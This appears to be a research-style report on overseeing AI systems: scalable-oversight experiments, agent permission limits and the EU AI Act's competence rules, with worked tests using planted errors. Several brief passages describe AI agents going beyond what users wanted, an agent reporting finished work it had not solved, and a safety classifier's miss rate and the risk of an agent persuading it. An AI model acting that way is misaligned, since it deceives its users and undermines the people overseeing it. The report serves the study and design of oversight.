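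### When nobody can judge the work unaided

Sometimes there is no better-qualified person to send the work to. An agent might change thousands of files overnight, or write code in a specialty that nobody at the company knows. One response is AI-assisted review, in which a second AI helps a person check the first one's work. The second AI might list possible flaws, explain an unfamiliar function or argue against the first AI's answer.

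It is hard to tell whether such help works when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers get around this with "sandwiching", an experimental design that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The name refers to an AI whose ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts:

1. Researchers choose a task that experts can judge but the participants cannot.
2. The participants do the task with an AI's help and no help from the experts.
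3. Experts, or an answer key, score the results.
4. The researchers compare these scores with those of the participants alone and the AI alone.

If the participants come close to the experts, the same method may help people oversee an AI that is better than any expert.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), people answered exam questions from specialist subjects and questions about long texts that they had little time to read. Those who could talk to an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot or people working alone, but worse than experts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two AIs argued for opposing answers about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate.

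Code review has given similar results. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by AI. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented some. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Unlike in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the people improved the results, perhaps because the critic gave them specific claims to check.

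All three experiments used models far weaker than today's, and most of the tasks had a known right answer. An agent that redesigns a payment system may make a hundred choices, none of which has a known right answer. The method also depends on experts who outperform the AI, so it becomes harder to apply as AI overtakes experts on more tasks. The helper may also share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

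Auto mode goes further and takes the person out of most decisions, relying on a classifier to block dangerous actions. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions it would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. Those wrongly blocked actions are acceptable because the agent usually finds another way, whereas a dangerous command might wipe a database.

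In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they can solve more problems without showing their reasoning. This affects both human overseers and any AI that helps them by reading the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's classifier does not depend on that reasoning because it sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Its designers left out the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade it to make a bad decision.

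### Limits, checks and refusal

If no reviewer can reliably catch an agent's mistakes, a deployer can still limit the damage. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it is. A company could let an agent edit a copy of the code but give it no password for the live system, or run it in a "sandbox", an isolated space where its commands cannot affect anything else. Sandboxes take effort to set up, and they no longer fully isolate an agent that needs access to the internet or other machines.

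Narrow permissions also make the remaining prompts more useful. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public interface were irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer. If only these actions needed approval, someone who now approves 100 actions would see about one prompt. The estimate comes from an AI's classification of single actions, and some reversible actions are still hard to undo, so more actions would need approval in practice.

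The company has to enforce the limits itself, because users tend to remove them. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules broad enough to let almost any command run without a prompt. The AI's access also matters more than approval prompts when something goes wrong. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had an outage that involved its AI coding tool Kiro. In Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*, employees say the AI had an operator's permissions and the change needed no second approval. According to GeekWire, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. If so, tighter access would have protected the service from people as well as from AI.

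A deployer can also limit agents to work that is easy to check. Software can test whether a new function returns the right totals, so a reviewer can concentrate on whether the tests cover what matters. The tests should not come only from the agent, because it could build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. An agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence that it has succeeded. Jarmak describes an evaluation in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved the problem in only 44%. Deciding in advance what counts as success suits human overseers better than approving commands, because it draws on their knowledge of what they want.

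Some work allows neither approach. An agent that adjusts drug doses in a hospital's live records could harm a patient before any test revealed the mistake. The hospital could let the agent propose changes for a pharmacist to make, but if the pharmacist cannot judge the proposals, the hospital should not use the agent for that job. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. In its own experiment, people who did so missed six out of seven dangerous commands, so a company that follows this advice should first test how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

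## The EU rule that overseers be competent, and how to test it

Companies that plant errors to test their reviewers do so by choice. In the European Union, the AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. But the Act does not say how an organisation should show that an overseer is competent. The rule's effect will depend largely on whether regulators accept a training certificate or ask for evidence that the person can catch the system's errors.

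### How the Act divides the work

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build in safeguards, such as a stop button, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of certain scans. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

Under Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Otherwise they are free to organise their own staff and resources.

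This division makes sense, because the provider knows how the system tends to fail and the deployer knows who is on shift. But both can formally comply without making oversight effective. For example, a provider can supply a clear manual and an override button to a hospital that gives its radiologist no time to use them. Only the word "support" in Article 26(2) might cover this lack of time, and the Act sets no maximum workload.

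### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4), which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, lists five abilities that a provider must make possible "as appropriate and proportionate". For a radiologist who oversees an AI that flags brain haemorrhages on CT scans, they would mean roughly this:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies. The radiologist has to know that the AI may mistake harmless calcium deposits for blood, and that it does worse on blurred scans or after brain surgery. Noticing a gradual decline is a job for the systemic layer.
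- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. This asks only for awareness, and people can know about the bias and still show it. Wrong advice still misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial, despite their training in AI.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 45 of them along with 95 healthy scans. Only 32% of its flags are right, although it catches 90% of the bleeds. A radiologist who reads a flag as "90% likely" has misunderstood it.
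- (d) Decide not to use the output, or override it. This takes permission and some confidence that using it will not be punished. The care coordinators at naviHealth could approve extra days in a nursing home, but had to answer for each one.
- (e) Interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state. The radiologist has to know when a run of errors justifies stopping the AI, and the hospital needs a way to work without it. In air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues note, many organisations keep a basic backup that does just enough to land every aircraft safely.

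The list of five abilities covers two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions well, epistemic access and causal power. It covers self-control only in part and omits intentions. It also treats automation bias only as excessive trust, so an overseer could have all five abilities and still make the results worse by repeatedly rejecting correct outputs.

### Later dates and a weaker literacy duty

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

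The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system that meets an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one such standard had been published, on providers' quality management. Even a good standard on oversight would help a provider with Article 14 more than a hospital with Article 26(2), because the presumption covers the system, not the person the hospital picks to oversee it.

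Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If the first unit of a model is sold before the relevant date, the high-risk rules do not apply to any unit of that model, even those sold later, until its design changes significantly. A private hospital could install a CT tool in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26(2), provided the same model was on sale in 2027. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which would presumably include Spain's VioGén.

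The Commission can also limit Article 14 for some regulated products if other EU law protects people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. It cannot limit Article 26, so a hospital's duty to choose competent overseers would remain.

The 2026 regulation also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Parliament and Council cite the burden on smaller companies as one reason. A draft published by the Council of the EU would have moved the duty from companies to governments and the Commission.

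A deployer could easily confuse the Article 4 duty with the Article 26(2) duty to assign competent overseers, which the regulation left unchanged. Article 4 covers everyone who works with AI on an organisation's behalf, whereas Article 26(2) requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence. A two-hour introduction to AI for all staff might satisfy Article 4, but it would be poor evidence that any one of them can oversee a CT tool.

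The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, suggest that a deployer cannot avoid these rules by giving a person the final say. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the guidelines as meaning that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose or the area in which it is used. The rules require human oversight of high-risk systems, so providing it cannot exempt a system from them.

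Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the draft more narrowly, as excluding only people who cannot in fact overturn the output. On either reading, hiring someone to click "approve" would not help, whereas the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions gave organisations a reason to try it. The guidelines will not be binding, but Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects the authorities enforcing the Act to use them as a benchmark.

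### Checklists and performance tests

The Act does not define "necessary competence". Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a deployer could later justify whatever it did as the best option. Careful organisations, especially small ones without a compliance department, may also give up on a useful system because they cannot tell whether their oversight is good enough.

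One way to check compliance is a list of yes-or-no items. Langer and colleagues give three examples taken almost directly from Article 14: someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI too much, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. An auditor could go through the list in an afternoon and apply it the same way to every hospital.

Bad oversight can pass a checklist if the items are too general. Rafaela Vasquez was trained and could brake the car, and Cigna's medical directors were qualified doctors. Asking about the average time per case would have exposed the problem at Cigna, and asking what else the overseer has to do would have revealed the tablet in Uber's cars. But Langer and colleagues point out that no such list could ever be complete, since one can always add another skill or another limit on working hours.

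The alternative is to watch overseers at work. In a performance test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect its errors, step in when they should and override the right outputs. Researchers can also compare two designs, for example to see whether a heat map on the scan helps radiologists catch more errors. Performance tests measure what the Act is meant to achieve, but they are expensive. They require people who know how to run and interpret them, the results may not carry over to another hospital, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests when the software or the staff change.

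Some AI outputs also have no agreed right answer. A later scan or an operation can confirm a brain haemorrhage, but whether a hiring score is fair depends on the definition of fairness, and the definitions cannot all be satisfied at once. A performance test could still show whether a hiring manager notices a garbled interview transcript, but not whether the resulting shortlist was fair.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with performance tests, for instance by adding a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That seems too lenient for high-stakes systems, because Uber might have got a clear pass on a checklist. A checklist is better at ruling out jobs that nobody could do in the time allowed, and the remaining jobs still need a performance test.

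Bauer is more sceptical of paperwork. A regulator can see that someone assigned an overseer and that the overseer had training, but not whether the person would override the right outputs, so Bauer calls procedure "a poor proxy" for working oversight. This is a premise of Bauer's formal model, not something the model proves. The evidence offered is a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. That study did not compare clinicians who had training records with clinicians who had none, so it supports the premise only indirectly. The Pakistani trial is closer to the point, since every physician in it could have produced a certificate. (Bauer also runs a compliance consultancy, which the paper declares.)

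Bauer's own remedy is for a firm that sells AI-assisted work to promise a payment if the work fails. A firm with capable people behind its AI can afford the promise more easily than one without. Suppose a failure costs the client v, and the client can prove it with probability θ. To make up for the failures that the client cannot prove, the payment must be at least

v/θ

If the client can prove half of all failures, the firm has to promise at least twice the loss. But courts may refuse to enforce a penalty above some multiple m of the loss, and the promise then works only if

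m ≥ 1/θ

Where courts enforce no more than the loss itself, m is 1 and the promise works only if every failure can be proved. Bauer argues that such courts might never allow larger promises, because they would never see a market in which those promises protect good oversight. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted this reason for a larger payment. A computer has checked part of the model's mathematics, but that check does not test the premise about paperwork.

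By planting errors in the AI's outputs, a hospital or regulator can observe much of the ability that Bauer treats as hidden, because the tester knows the right answers in advance. Bauer's premise does hold for ordinary work, where nobody knows which outputs are wrong until much later, if ever.

### One assignment, worked through

The documentation template by Gaube and colleagues is a practical place to start. For each layer of oversight, the deployer describes the task, the supporting technology, the people and the organisation around them. It then sets out how those people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. The template's worked example for head CT scans can be condensed as follows:

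| | Single scans | Patterns over many scans | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The radiologist who writes the report | Senior radiologists, clinical safety staff and system designers | Compliance officers and regulators |
| What they watch | The AI's flags and heat maps, compared with the scan, earlier images and the patient's history | Flag rates, clusters of overrides, processing times and incident reports, weekly or monthly | Audits, reports of harm and negligence claims |
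| Skills | Reading head CTs under time pressure, and knowing where the AI is weak | Audit, incident investigation and an understanding of AI performance | Medical-device rules and auditing |
| Authority | Ignore or override an output, or stop displaying the AI's results | Restrict or suspend the AI, or require retraining | Order corrections, restrict use or withdraw certification |
| Whom they call | The emergency, stroke or neurosurgery team about the patient, a colleague for a second opinion, and safety staff about repeated errors | The provider, the IT department and the hospital's managers | The hospital and the provider |

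Suppose the AI does not flag a scan at 3 a.m., but the radiologist sees a thin layer of blood under the skull. The radiologist corrects the report, phones the neurosurgeon and files a discrepancy report. A week later, the safety team finds four similar misses, all from a scanner whose software had just changed. The team stops using the AI on that scanner and tells the provider.

A hospital would still have to fill in many details. "Senior radiologists" is a group, and each shift needs a named person and a deputy. At night, an outside company may read the scans, possibly with a different AI, so its radiologists need to know whom to call at the hospital. Gaube and colleagues say the risks of this job include delayed escalation and doubt about when to intervene, but their example has no time limits, no rule for an unanswered call and no test of whether the radiologist catches errors.

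### Testing the radiologist with planted errors

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of oversight, and each suggests a different test. In a handover, people take over when the AI fails, so a hospital can switch the AI off for an hour and see whether staff still read urgent scans in time. For error detection, the hospital can plant errors in the AI's output and see whether staff catch them. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which the hospital can check by scoring the person, the AI and the two together on the same scans.

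A planted-error test for the CT tool could run like this:

1. The safety team picks archived scans whose diagnosis later events confirmed, and removes the patients' details.
2. It replaces the AI's correct output with a wrong one. Some of the errors should be missed bleeds and others false flags, modelled on the AI's known weaknesses.
3. It slips these scans into the radiologist's normal queue when nothing urgent is waiting. The software keeps the reports out of patients' records, and reveals the test before the radiologist can phone anyone.
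4. It counts how many planted errors the radiologist corrects, separately for each kind.

Separate counts matter because an average can hide a serious weakness, as it did with the AI-drafted discharge summaries.

To be 95% confident that a radiologist catches more than 80% of errors, the hospital needs to plant 14 errors if the radiologist misses none. A radiologist who caught 80% would catch all 14 only about 4% of the time, because 0.8^14 is 0.044. With one miss the hospital needs 22 planted errors, and with two it needs 30. These figures cover one kind of error, so testing for missed bleeds and false flags separately would double them.

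Errors should be about as common in the test as in the radiologist's normal work, because people look harder when errors are common. A special session of 28 scans, half of them with errors, would save time but overstate how well the radiologist catches errors. If the AI is normally wrong on 5% of scans, the test should include 14 errors among about 280 scans. A radiologist who reads 40 scans a day would finish in seven days of ordinary work, and the only extra work would be the 14 planted scans.

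The hospital also has to check how often the radiologist wrongly changes correct outputs. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the radiologist catches 80% of its errors, the overall error rate falls only if the radiologist wrongly changes fewer than 4.2% of its correct outputs. The hospital could tolerate more false alarms than this, since a missed bleed usually does more harm than a false alarm. The results should stay out of pay reviews, because a radiologist who expects punishment for each planted error missed has a good reason to flag everything.

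If fourteen errors per person is too many for a small hospital, it could plant three for each of 20 radiologists. If they caught 48 of the 60, the department's true detection rate would probably lie between about 68% and 89%. Three errors are too few to judge any one radiologist, but the combined result is enough to show whether the job is feasible. If most of the department misses the same kind of error, the hospital should change the software or the workload before it blames anyone. If only a few people miss it, they may need training or a second reader.

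Staff who watch for long-term patterns need a test too. The hospital could give the safety team a copy of its dashboard in which the AI's accuracy slowly falls, and measure how many weeks pass before someone reports the decline.

### An escalation path for a night shift

An overseer who spots a problem may still need someone else's help to deal with it. A usable escalation path has triggers, people to call, time limits and a default action if nobody answers. For the CT tool, a hospital might write something like this, with its own numbers:

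| Trigger | Whom to call | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist and the AI disagree about a bleed, and the radiologist is unsure | The senior radiologist on call, then a named deputy | 10 minutes each | Set the AI's result aside, report that a bleed is not ruled out, and phone the treating doctor |
| The radiologist notices six or more AI errors in a shift of 40 scans | The clinical safety officer on call | 1 hour | The radiologist switches the AI off, and staff sort the queue by clinical urgency |
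| Weekly figures fall outside the agreed range | The head of radiology | 1 working day | The safety officer suspends the AI for the affected scanner or patients |
| The AI may have contributed to serious harm | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | The hospital reports the incident to the authorities itself |

Only the last row comes from the Act. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that cannot reach the provider about a serious incident takes over the provider's reporting duties. The European Commission page also lists a duty to suspend a system, and to tell the provider and the authorities, when using it as instructed may create a risk. The Act does not cover the earlier steps inside the hospital, such as how a radiologist who suspects a problem at 3 a.m. reaches someone who can suspend the system.

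A trigger must rarely go off when the AI is working normally. If the radiologist usually notices AI errors on 5% of scans, a shift of 40 scans will contain two on average. A trigger of two errors would go off in 60% of normal shifts, and staff would soon ignore it. A trigger of six would go off in about one in 72 normal shifts. If the error rate jumped to 20%, it would go off in 84% of shifts. A slower decline would not set it off, so the path also needs the weekly figures.

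The time limits should depend on the patient's needs. If the treating doctor must have an answer within 30 minutes and the final phone call takes five, there is room for two people with 10 minutes each, but not three. If each independently answers within the limit 80% of the time, nobody will answer 4% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because one large emergency can keep both of them busy. The hospital will therefore use the default fairly often, so it needs one it can accept.

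A good default is one that the person on the spot has the authority to carry out, and it does not let a disputed AI output stand just because nobody responds. With a default, Duke's sepsis nurses would have known what to do when they couldn't reach a busy physician. Under the default in the first row, the treating doctor learns of the uncertainty. This matters because a clot-dissolving drug that helps many stroke patients can kill one who has a bleed.

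Defaults have drawbacks too, because some urgent scans may wait longer each time the radiologist switches off the AI. If the alarm was false, that delay has no benefit. The hospital can test the path by making a few unannounced calls at night and timing the answers.

### Two overseers who wait for each other

Writing down who does what can expose a problem before anyone runs a test. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, an AI scores applicants from 0 to 100 using transcripts of their recorded job interviews. Poor sound makes the transcripts worse, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, so those applicants may get lower scores than they deserve. Setting out the roles and decision thresholds revealed the risk that two overseers would each leave the oversight to the other.

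Gaube and colleagues' completed template shows how each of the two overseers could come to wait for the other, although they do not identify the two. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician watches the system's overall performance, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems concern fairness. Each reports to the others, and all of them intervene at their own discretion. The technician and the compliance officers are allowed to stop the AI but are not required to.

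Suppose the manager reports three applicants with garbled transcripts. The technician sees that the average transcription error is within limits and waits for the compliance officer to decide whether this is discrimination. The compliance officer waits for the technician to show that the problem affects a whole group. Both have the skill and authority to act, and both can later point to a report they sent, but the AI keeps scoring applicants while they wait.

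The Act has a stricter rule for AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities. Two overseers are safer than one here because the deployer can't act until both have verified the match. In the hiring example, however, the AI keeps running unless an overseer steps in, so adding a second overseer can make it easier for the first to do nothing.

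The employer could fix this by making one person responsible for the decision. For example, after a report, the technician could have two working days to compare scores for applicants with good and poor transcripts. The compliance officer would then have one more day to decide whether to stop the AI. If the officer didn't decide by then, the AI would stop scoring interviews with poor transcripts, and the hiring manager would assess those applicants from the recordings.
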